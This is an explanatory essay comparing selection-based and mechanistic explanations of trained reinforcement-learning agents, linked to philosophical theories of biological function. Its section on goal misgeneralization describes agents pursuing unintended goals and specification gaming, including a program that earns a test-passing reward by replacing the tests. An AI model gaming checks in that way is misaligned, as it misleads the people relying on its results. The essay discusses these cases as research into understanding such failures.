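# Explaining trained agents by what they were selected for or by how they work

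## Trained agents and two ways to explain them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, a rule scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers have trained game-playing programs this way and now use the same method on large language models. An explanation of what the resulting agent does can refer either to what the training rewarded or to the computation that now produces the agent's actions. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about a similar choice, whether the function of a heart depends on the history that put it there or on what it does in the body today.

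A small agent shows the difference between explaining an agent by what it was selected for and explaining it by how it works. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse still navigated the mazes but often went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

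The agent's move can be explained by its training. Moves towards the corner led to reward, so training strengthened the tendency to make them. This is a *selection explanation*, which explains a feature of an agent by the past effects for which training preserved it. It is a kind of *teleological explanation*, which cites what something is for. The move can also be explained by what happened inside the network. At the moment of choice, the values of certain internal states made "up" more probable than "left". This is a *mechanistic explanation*, which explains behaviour by the internal parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that some relevant parts of one of these maze agents are grids of numbers that track the position of the cheese. They could partly redirect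 the mouse by editing these grids.

Both answers can be true of the same mouse. People disagree about how much each explains, and about which to trust when the mouse is in a maze unlike any it trained on.

### How reward changes a policy

The *policy* is the trained network that turns an agent's observations into a choice of action. In the maze, it takes in an image and outputs a probability for each possible move. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The maze network has about 3.5 million of them. The *reward* is a number computed during training and used to adjust those parameters. The mouse received a positive reward for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a maze. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent met in training. The mouse trained on mazes with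 the cheese near the top-right corner, so a maze with the cheese at the bottom left is *out of distribution*.

The simplest algorithm in the family that trained the maze agent is REINFORCE. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, the algorithm starts from some initial parameters, runs the policy for one episode and records each situation, action and reward. For each step it adds up the rewards from that step on, counting later ones less, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Then it runs another episode with the changed policy, and so on until the policy settles. In the more general form that current algorithms share, the update is

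$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and engineers choose the constant of proportionality, a small number called the learning rate. The sum runs over the time steps $t$ of the episode. At step $t$, the agent is in situation $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The *advantage* $A_t$ measures how much better things went after the action than expected. A common way to compute it is to take the *return*, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, and subtract an estimate of the return that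 $s_t$ usually leads to.

Suppose that at a junction the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.6 and "left" 0.4, the mouse goes up, and the advantage is +1. In a toy policy with one adjustable score per move and a learning rate of 0.5, a single update raises the probability of "up" to about 0.69. An advantage of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.50, and an advantage of zero would have left it unchanged. Plain REINFORCE uses the return instead of the advantage, but the sign has the same effect. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a negative return pushes the parameters in the opposite direction and makes the action less likely.

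Reward appears in the formula only in $A_t$, a factor that multiplies the gradient. One can compute the gradient without knowing the reward. The reward then helps determine whether the parameters move along that gradient or against it, and how far.

The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes clear why. Training aims to raise $J(\theta)$, the average total reward $R(\tau)$ over all the episodes $\tau$ that the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. A change in the parameters alters how probable an episode is. It does not alter what that episode earns. The derivative therefore falls on the probability alone, and a standard identity turns the result into

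$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over episodes. The probability of an episode is a product of the chance of its starting situation, the chances of the environment's responses and the chances of the policy's choices. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$. The other factors drop out, which leaves the sum of gradients in the update rule with the reward standing outside as a multiplier.

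Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent with Proximal Policy Optimization, a refinement of the basic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. This algorithm also trains a *critic* to predict the return, and uses that prediction to calculate the advantage. Reward therefore has a second use, as the critic's training target, and if the critic and the policy share layers, training the critic also changes some of the policy's parameters. The mouse's moves still come from the policy's output, not the critic's.

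Language models learn by the same kind of update. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text, although many implementations treat the whole answer as one action. The reward comes from a model of human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. In his lecture slides, Lambert calls reinforcement learning the "load-bearing step" in training the most capable models.

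Reward is only a number, so the update doesn't record what it was given for. If the cheese is always in the corner, every run that reaches the cheese also reaches the corner, and the parameters change by the same amount whichever one the designers wanted the agent to reach.

A deployed policy normally receives no reward. Engineers freeze the parameters, and the network continues to turn observations into actions. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* points out that even during training, the policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which is ordinarily used to update the parameters between actions. However, some agents keep learning while in use, and a designer can include the latest reward among the observations, which makes it an input like any other. Some researchers go further and argue that trained agents do not aim at reward, but the update rule alone is not enough to support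 that claim.

### Goal misgeneralization

The corner-seeking mouse is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues call the reward function used in training the intended objective, $R$. In the new environment, the agent appears to optimise a different reward function, which they call its behavioural objective, $R'$. In the maze, $R$ rewards reaching the cheese, while $R'$ rewards reaching the corner.

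To make "appears to optimise" exact, they compare two hypotheses about a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. Either the behaviour is that of an "agent" directed at some reward function, or it is that of a "device", a policy that optimises nothing. Each hypothesis gets a probability by averaging over its candidates:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

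The weights $\eta$ are priors: how plausible each reward function $R$ or device $d$ is before anyone has watched the agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate behavioural objective.

This definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to contain a state that represents the corner. It also depends on the priors. A device that simply goes up and right whenever it can would account for many of the runs to the corner, so someone who found such devices very plausible beforehand could decline to call the mouse goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues calculated the two probabilities explicitly only in a small gridworld. For the larger mazes, they relied on the more informal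 judgement that a plausible substitute goal fits what the agent does.

A mouse that got stuck or walked into walls would show a failure of capability instead. The difference affects how to fix the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of what its actions lead to and a learned estimate of reward. Better predictions would help such an agent if it was blundering, but they could do harm if its estimate of reward was systematically off, because it would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

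*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from "specification gaming", in which the reward itself is badly specified. *Reward Function Design* cites the boat in the game Coast Runners, which got a high score in a way its designers did not want, and a reward for passing software tests that a program can collect by replacing the tests. Applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour shows which fault is present. The boat scores well, but the mouse sitting in an empty corner scores nothing, so the mouse's reward function was right about the new maze even though training had not produced a policy that scored well on it there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both faults, because designers may specify a goal imperfectly and what the agent learns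 from it may then generalise badly.

### What an explanation has to explain

The question "why did the mouse go to the corner?" can mean two things. It can mean why the agent tends to go there at all, when a randomly initialised network would wander. The answer to that lies in the training, and one can check it by training again with the cheese somewhere else. The question can also mean how the network got from this image to this move. Answering that requires tracing the computation, and the natural check is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an internal state to see what that state causes.

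An engineer about to release the agent will care more about what it will do in a new maze. *Utility ≠ Reward* describes an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit door of each maze, where the door is always red in training. Testers then give it mazes with blue doors and red objects. It might go to the doors, twitch and walk into walls, or skillfully find the red objects. All three behaviors fit the same reward history, so the engineer can't predict which will occur just from knowing that the agent earned reward for reaching exits. An explanation of how the network works would help only if it covered what the network does with blue doors, and an explanation of how it handled one familiar maze might not.

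Saying what an agent is "for" or "after" can also mean several different things. One is the *purpose of the training*, which belongs to the people who set it up. They wanted a mouse that fetches cheese, and they wrote a reward to match. People in the field tend to describe this purpose as the agent's own. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, quote Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". They also discuss the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be expressed as the maximisation of reward, and stress that it holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One axiom requires a ranking between any two outcomes, which someone who thinks happiness and justice are incomparable would reject. But even if the hypothesis always held, we would learn from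 it only how to express a purpose as a number, not what a trained network contains. *Utility ≠ Reward* gives the example of a bottle cap, which can be heavily optimised for its purpose without itself optimising for anything.

The *function of a part* differs from a goal of the whole. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) observes that a heart can perform its function well or badly but is not an agent. Similarly, he says that AlexNet, a network that sorts images into categories, has a function but pursues no goal. In his view, training can give functions to parts of a network much as natural selection gives them to organs, because training preserves the combinations of parameters that have the right effects and modifies the rest.

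A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the agent towards it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* includes learned representations that play this role implicitly, as well as explicit lists of aims. The mouse's route doesn't show whether it has a represented goal of reaching the corner, since a habit of going up and right would take it to many top-right corners even if nothing inside it stood for a corner. Butlin uses "goal" more broadly. He attributes goals to whole systems because of how reinforcement learning shaped them, even if engineers have since frozen their parameters, and he says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

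"Function" has two established senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) discusses both. A trait's *selected-effects function* is the effect that explains why selection kept it. For example, animals still have hearts because hearts pump blood. A part's *causal-role function* is what it now contributes to a capacity of the system containing it, whatever its history.

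## What philosophers of biology mean by function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Biologists call the pumping its function but not the thumping, even though doctors find the sound useful. The selected-effects and causal-role theories both try to explain this difference.

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) lists three things philosophers commonly want from a theory of function. First, it should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and holds up glasses, but only the breathing is a function. Second, it should make sense of explanations like "zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies", where an effect of a trait appears to explain why the trait exists. Third, it should allow for malfunction, because a broken arm still has a function it can't perform. Philosophers call this last the "normativity"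 of functions, though it has nothing to do with ethics.

The zebra explanation is puzzling because causes come before effects. A zebra must have stripes before they can deter flies, so it's unclear how deterring flies could explain the stripes.

### Wright and the leaking hose

Philosophers in the mid-twentieth century tried to treat functional explanations as deductions. Carl Hempel asked whether one could deduce that an animal has a heart from the facts that it is in working order and needs its blood to circulate. As Cummins (1975) recounts in *Functional Analysis*, the deduction fails because an artificial pump could also circulate the blood. Adding the premise that only a heart can circulate blood makes the argument valid, but that premise is false. The left kidney raises a similar problem because its function is to remove waste from the blood, but the right kidney could normally do this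 alone.

In a 1973 article called "Functions", Larry Wright dropped deduction and looked to causal history. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. They also make sounds, but they aren't there because of the sounds. The analysis also covers artefacts, such as a kettle's handle, which is there because it lets people lift the kettle. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and describes much of the later literature as refinement of his idea.

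Christopher Boorse's reply, *Wright on Functions* (1976), contains the best-known counterexample. A scientist has connected a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would be awake to fix it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but releasing chlorine isn't the function of the leak.

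Anything that helps keep itself in existence can satisfy Wright's conditions in this way. The leak persists, but it wasn't selected over any alternative. Cummins objected more generally that the "because" in "hearts are there because they pump blood" needs analysis as much as the word "function" does.

### Selected effects

In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects theory, which explains that "because" by natural selection or a comparable process. Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) illustrates the theory with zebra stripes. Tsetse flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, for reasons that biologists don't fully understand. Stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and the offspring inherited the stripes. Stripes are common today partly because earlier stripes deterred flies. This explanation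 doesn't place an effect before its cause, because the earlier stripes belonged to the ancestors of today's zebras.

Stripes also entertain tourists on safari, but this had no part in their spread, so it isn't their function. Heart sounds accompanied pumping throughout the heart's history, but they made no difference to which animals survived. An animal whose heart pumped equally well in silence would have been just as likely to survive, so the sounds are a by-product of pumping, which is a function of the heart.

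Millikan's version requires copying. An item has a *direct proper function* if it belongs to a line of items copied from earlier ones, and the line continued because of what the earlier ones did. She adds *derived proper functions* for new items made by a device whose own function is to make such things. If a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, the pattern still has the derived function of matching the background. Millikan notes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that when the device works under abnormal conditions, what it makes may be unable to perform its function.

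The theory also needs a limit on how far back in a trait's history to look. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, give the example of feathers, which probably evolved first as insulation in dinosaurs and only later helped with flight. Ostriches inherited wings from flying ancestors and now use them for balance and display. Godfrey-Smith counts only the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained a trait, so an ostrich's wings no longer have the function of flying. Philosophers also dispute how precisely a selection history determines a trait's function.

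### Causal roles

Cummins rejected Wright and his predecessors' assumption that a part's function explains why the part is there. He thought this was true only of artefacts, where the function is someone's reason for putting the part in place. The upright pointer of a sundial is there because someone wanted it to cast a shadow. If the pointer were instead a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, local people might have used it for centuries to tell the time, but the shadow it casts wouldn't explain why it was there. In Cummins's view, a heart's function doesn't explain why animals have hearts either, because nobody put them there.

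He argued that natural selection doesn't fill the gap. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is losing water. An organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and the mutations behind those genes occurred whether or not a vacuole would be useful. Selection can eliminate organisms with bad genetic plans, but it cannot change an organism's plan. It therefore explains why organisms with vacuoles have survived, but not why they have vacuoles.

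Defenders of selected effects can accept much of this. Garson doubts that selection explains why one particular zebra has stripes, which seems to be a matter of inheritance and development. He claims only that selection helps explain why stripes occur in the zebra population. The trait doesn't have to be common. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and selection may keep such a trait at a low frequency. Cummins's argument therefore narrows what selected-effects explanations cover, but it doesn't show that they explain nothing.

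For Cummins, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. A factory line can produce a car because each worker or machine can complete one simpler task, and the tasks happen in a certain order. The function of each worker on the line is whatever we cite when we explain how the line produces the car. More exactly, let $x$ be a part of a system $s$, and let $A$ be an analysis of how $s$ is able to do $\psi$. Relative to $A$, the function of $x$ in $s$ is to do $\phi$ if:

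- $x$ is capable of doing $\phi$ in $s$, and
- $A$ adequately explains the ability of $s$ to do $\psi$ partly by citing the ability of $x$ to do $\phi$.

Let $s$ be the circulatory system and $\psi$ the transport of food, oxygen and waste. A good analysis cites the heart's ability to pump, so pumping is a function of the heart. But we could also let $\psi$ be the production of the system's throbbing noise. Each part contributes a sound, and the heart sets the tempo, so making a noise also seems to be a function of the heart under this definition.

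Cummins saw this problem and answered that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's ability and different in kind from it, and when the way the parts are organised accounts for much of the system's ability. Explaining how a brain solves logic problems by citing components that can only store ones and zeros would do well on all three criteria, while explaining a noise by citing smaller noises would do badly. Cummins accepted that this leaves no sharp line between functions and other effects, and that talk of functions gradually becomes less appropriate as the analysis explains less.

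He also separated functions from survival. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive and reproduce, biologists would still want to know how pigeons fly and would still say the wings enable flight.

### Accidents, failures and newcomers

Heart sounds can save a life if they alert a doctor to a problem in time. On the selected-effects theory, this benefit is a lucky accident, however many lives it saves, unless selection starts to favour hearts for their sounds. On Cummins's theory, whether making sounds is a function of the heart depends on which ability we are explaining. The sounds don't help move blood, but he allows that if some psychological ability depended on a regular thump, producing the thump would be a function of the heart relative to that ability.

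Critics object that Cummins's account counts too many effects as functions. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, point out that neurons produce heat as well as electrical signals, and that both effects are causal roles. Cummins can answer that the signals belong to a much richer analysis than the heat does. But this ranks the two effects by how interesting they are to explain, and his critics wanted a fact about neurons that makes only one of them a function.

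Malfunction is harder for Cummins to explain. His definition requires a part to be able to perform its function, so a heart that has permanently lost the ability to pump no longer has the function of pumping. We can say that the heart has changed and that the blood has stopped moving, but not that the heart is failing to do its job. On the selected-effects theory, a heart's function depends on its history, so it still has the function of pumping even when it can no longer pump. Garson considers this a major advantage, since much of medicine deals with body parts that don't do what they should.

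Brandon Conley has proposed a repair for causal-role theories. As Dong and Piccinini describe it, a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. On this view, a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning because other hearts pump. This works for an isolated failure, but it requires deciding which parts and systems count as similar, and it gives less guidance if most of them fail at once.

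Cummins's theory, however, has the advantage with new traits. Suppose a mutation lets a bacterium digest a sugar that its ancestors couldn't use. On Cummins's theory, the new enzyme has a function immediately, because it helps explain how the bacterium feeds itself. On the selected-effects theory, digesting the new sugar can't yet be a function, because selection hasn't had time to favour it. Dong and Piccinini find this counterintuitive, since the bacterium is already benefiting.

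Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, reply that most new traits are modifications of old ones and inherit their functions. Early eyes were patches of cells that detected light. When a patch first folded inwards, it could also detect the light's direction. They argue that the patch's function was still to detect light, and that detecting direction was a beneficial side effect at that point. Detecting direction became a function after selection had favoured folded patches for it. They accept that a new trait with no precursor would have no function, however useful it was.

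The philosopher Donald Davidson described the extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out and behaves as Davidson would have. Swampman's heart pumps, but Swampman has no ancestors, and natural selection shaped no part of it. On the selected-effects theory, pumping is therefore not the function of Swampman's heart, and the heart wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped. On Cummins's theory, pumping is the function of Swampman's heart as much as it was of Davidson's, because both bodies circulate blood in the same way.

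Many people take Swampman as a reason to reject the selected-effects theory. Millikan accepted the result, and had already written in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have the wrong history. How much the case matters depends on what a theory of function is for. Garson treats his theory as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", which should fit how biologists, who never meet a Swampman, use the word "function" but doesn't have to match people's intuitions. The case does show that, on a historical theory, two physically identical hearts can differ in function. Someone who only wants to know what Swampman's heart will do next can ignore that difference.

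### Selection without reproduction

The standard selected-effects theory covers only things that reproduce or are copied. Garson's *generalized* theory drops this restriction. On his view, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. "Differential retention" means that one thing lasts longer than its rivals, even if none of them leaves descendants.

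His main reason comes from research on the brain. Many neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In experiments that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published in 1963, covering one of a kitten's eyes from birth left most of these neurons responding only to the open eye, even after the cover came off. When experimenters deprived a kitten of sight in both eyes, its neurons went on responding to both, which suggests that disuse alone doesn't explain the loss. The researchers inferred that connections from the open eye compete with connections from the covered eye and displace them.

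These connections, called synapses, don't have offspring, but some stay and others disappear. Garson argues that a surviving synapse nevertheless gains a function, which is whatever it did that caused it to survive, such as carrying visual information. He argues that the reasons for accepting the standard theory apply here too, rather than relying on a resemblance between brains and evolution. Carrying information explains why this synapse is there and its rival isn't. The synapse's history separates that effect from accidental ones. The synapse could also later lose the ability to carry information while keeping the history that gave it the function. He says the same about learning by trial and error, in which an animal tries several behaviours and keeps the one that brings a reward.

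The brain's general ability to sort its connections presumably evolved because it helped animals adapt, so Millikan could instead say that the connections it produces, including the synapse, have derived functions. Garson accepts that this gives similar results, but he objects that it keeps the copying requirement without justifying it.

One possible reason is that dropping the requirement would make too many things count as having functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a hard rock malfunctions if it wears away. The philosopher Tim Lewens concluded from similar cases that trying to separate genuine functions from "as-if" functions is a waste of time. Garson instead keeps the phrase "within a population". The rocks don't form a population, because how long one rock lasts has no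 effect on how long the others do.

Neander objected that rocks in a pile do affect one another, since hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson answered that members of a population must interact with many other members, not only with their neighbours. One can measure this by dividing the number of interacting pairs by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but only one is still connected two weeks later, so the success of any one connection means the failure of all the others.

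Critics then pointed out that rocks in a tumbler all collide with one another, so Garson changed the condition again in 2024. The members of a population must be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource. Animals at a waterhole qualify, whether they compete for the water or help each other reach it, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because they aren't using anything up.

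Garson has two replies to the reasonable suspicion that he designed this condition to exclude rocks. The first is that biologists attribute functions to hearts and not to rocks, and a theory of function should respect that. The second is that requiring copying wouldn't remove the problem either, because critics have described clay crystals and machine-copied ball bearings that seem to meet the standard theory's conditions but have no functions. The condition also excludes some processes in the brain. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly activates another. Garson says this creates no new function if there is no competition. The condition also bears on whether training a neural network can give functions to its parts.

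### Contributions to goals

A third group of philosophers thinks that a function doesn't require a history but does require more than a causal role. On the *goal-contribution account* of Gualtiero Piccinini and colleagues, a trait's functions are its regular contributions to the goals of organisms. Dong and Piccinini list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Pumping blood regularly contributes to survival, so it is a function of the heart. The bacterium's new enzyme has a function as soon as it reliably helps the bacterium live. A headache might save someone's life by sending them to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, but that is not a function of the headache, because headaches don't regularly save people from bombs.

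"Regularly" can't mean "usually", since very few sperm ever fertilise an egg. The answer in Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, is to look only at the occasions when a trait does contribute to a goal. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{fertilises an egg}) \approx 0, \qquad P(\text{fertilises an egg} \mid \text{contributes to a goal}) \approx 1$$

Dong and Piccinini use the same idea to deal with malfunction. Imagine a pneumonia pandemic so severe that most lungs stop supplying oxygen, so that lungs in general no longer contribute to survival. Dong and Piccinini hold that supplying oxygen is still their function, because that is how lungs would contribute if they did.

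In a comment on their post, Hundertmark asks whether an activity can be the function of a type of trait even if no trait of that type performs it. If it can, then wombs have the function of releasing eggs, since releasing eggs would help with reproduction if wombs could do it. If at least some traits of the type must perform the activity, then a bad enough pandemic would still take away the function of lungs. One could appeal to lungs that worked before the pandemic, but then the account would depend on the past after all.

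Dong and Piccinini also suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. On their account, selection can favour an effect because it is already a function, whereas Millikan and Neander hold that past selection makes it a function.

Cummins made an argument against earlier theories that also bears on this one. If we define functions as contributions to some goal chosen in advance, we still have to say why those contributions should be called functions. Piccinini and colleagues answer that organisms must pursue their four goals for populations of them to continue to exist. That is a reason to care about the goals, but it doesn't obviously explain why a body part should be *for* them. Supporters of selected effects can at least point to how the effect led to the part being there.

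### Does selection do any work?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon make four objections to selected-effects theories, two of which concern how traits are classified. A heart's red colour passes from parent to offspring as reliably as its ability to pump, so if inheritance is enough, being red is one of its functions. Wisdom teeth are also inherited, and in about a quarter of modern humans they come through at a bad angle or get stuck in the jaw. A theory based only on inheritance can't separate useful traits from neutral or harmful ones, or proper functions from incidental ones.

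García-Valdecasas and Deacon acknowledge that these two objections apply only to versions of the theory that leave out the idea of selection *for* an effect. Elliott Sober illustrated that idea with a toy that sieves balls by size. If the smallest balls are all green, green balls collect at the bottom because they are small, not because they are green. Similarly, selection may have left us with red hearts without favouring them for being red. Millikan's and Neander's theory, as philosophers usually state it, includes this distinction.

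The other two objections apply to every version, including Garson's. The critics argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work by staying alive and producing more offspring, antibodies or synapses than will survive, and without that surplus there would be nothing to select. The critics also argue that the theory leads to a regress, because the function of today's hearts depends on the selection of earlier hearts, which depended on those hearts working well, and so on.

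A selected-effects theorist can accept that selection, like a sieve, supplies no energy. A sieve still affects which balls end up at the bottom. If no flies had bothered zebras, stripeless zebras might have done just as well. The theory explains why stripes are common, but not how a zebra grows them or stays alive, which are questions for physiology.

The regress can also stop at a useful effect that wasn't yet a function. Earlier hearts had to pump for selection to favour them, but pumping didn't already have to be their function. The first organ that moved fluid around a body could have done so by accident, and this effect would have become its function once selection had favoured the organ for it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would probably answer that this is their point, since the benefit came first and selection only preserved it. But the two sides can then agree about what happened,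 and their disagreement is about whether to call that first benefit a function.

This reply doesn't answer all of the criticism. If a heart's function consists in its history, having that function doesn't help pump blood today. García-Valdecasas and Deacon want functions to be present causes, so they propose defining them by the work an organism does from moment to moment to avoid breaking down. For example, one could compare the work a mammal does to keep warm with the rate at which it loses heat. They describe the overall measure as crude and note that their approach has much in common with Cummins's.

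### What each theory is good for

In the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, William Harvey worked out that the heart circulates the blood. García-Valdecasas and Deacon mention a standard objection: if functions are selected effects, Harvey could only have identified the heart's function by luck. But Harvey was explaining how a body moves its blood, and for that he needed to know about chambers, valves and vessels. Cummins's theory describes that kind of discovery well, but it doesn't help explain why so many animals have hearts.

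The selected-effects theory answers that second question well. It also provides a standard that a damaged heart can fail to meet. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient may care more about what the heart contributes to survival now, which is the focus of the goal-contribution account.

The answers can differ when circumstances change. Cummins imagines freshwater protozoans that survive a move to salt water, where they no longer need to expel excess water. He would say that their contractile vacuoles had lost their function, because the protozoans no longer used the ability that the vacuoles helped to explain. A selected-effects theorist could still say, at least for the first few generations, that the vacuoles are for expelling water and that this is why the protozoans have them. A biologist would have to examine the living cells to find out what the vacuoles do in salt water.

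## The case for explaining agents by what training selected

Butlin extends the selected-effects theory from natural selection to learning from feedback. If training keeps a feature of a network because of one of its effects, producing that effect is the feature's function.

Butlin takes part of this argument from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea lists the kinds of process that create functions, instead of looking for a single definition that covers every function and excludes the leaking hose. He includes natural selection and learning from feedback, because both build complex systems that can bring about an outcome in many conditions. Butlin adds that the ability to learn has a function of its own, since either evolution or an engineer produced it.

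If parts of a trained network have the functions that training selected them for, they can malfunction. Suppose training preserved a pattern of activity in an image classifier because the pattern picked out pandas. When the same pattern responds to a gibbon, it fails to perform that function. A description of the calculations alone gives no basis for calling this a malfunction, since the network computed exactly what its parameters specify.

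### Why DQN has a goal and AlexNet doesn't

A heart has a function but no goal, so Butlin needs to say what else a goal requires. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. For Dretske, a system acts when it has learned to behave in a certain way when in a particular internal state, and learned this partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets acts in this sense. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state brings food, which strengthens the connection between the state and the pecking.

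AlexNet, the image classifier, also meets these conditions. Its training compares each guess with the correct label and adjusts the parameters, so a pattern that correlates with pandas comes to cause the answer "panda". Dretske's theory therefore implies that AlexNet is an agent, which Butlin considers a mistake.

He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. AlexNet's answer about one image has no effect on which image comes next, but DQN's moves change what appears on the screen. AlexNet is also given the right answer every time during training, while DQN is given only the change in the score, and a move that earns nothing now may be necessary for a high score later.

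DQN deals with this by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, the algorithm calculates an error:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then changes $Q(s,a)$ to reduce the error.

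Suppose a game offers a choice between a gem and a door. Taking the gem earns 1 point and ends the game. Behind the door is a chest, and opening it earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. When DQN first opens the chest, the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time DQN goes through the door it earns nothing, but the estimate for the door rises to 2.25, which is half of 0.9 × 5. With practice, the door's estimate approaches 9 and the gem's approaches 1, so DQN learns to pass up the gem.

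DQN goes through the door because of what it can get afterwards, which Butlin calls *instrumental* behaviour. On his account, a system is an agent if some of its outputs result from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. The system doesn't need to represent where its actions lead. One simple method plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action, and Butlin counts the systems it produces as agents. He doesn't count a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices never change its situation. He also excludes a program that plans a route on a map its programmers supplied, because it has learned nothing. That last verdict will seem odd to anyone who thinks that whether a system is pursuing a goal depends on what it is doing now.

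Butlin considers a case in which engineers record what DQN does in every situation and train a second network, by supervised learning, to make the same moves. This mimic plays just as DQN does, but Butlin says it isn't an agent. DQN's training responded to the rewards that followed each move, whereas the mimic's training only compared its moves with the recorded ones. DQN's rewards explain the mimic's moves only because they help explain the moves it was trained to copy.

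Butlin puts language models that have only learned to predict the next word in the same group as AlexNet. When people use these models to write long passages, each word becomes part of the next input, but nothing in the models' training depended on that. For a model to choose one word for the sake of later ones, he says, its outputs must have affected its inputs during training, and it must have some way to evaluate a whole sequence. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can meet both conditions.

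### Training and what internal states represent

Other philosophers use training history to explain what the internal states of a language model are about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a configuration of parameters gets its function from its role in reducing prediction error. A network that keeps track of some physics can more easily predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training on the text can select for states that track the physical world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses Shea's theory, under which an outcome would count as a success for such a model if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the tendency that produced it.

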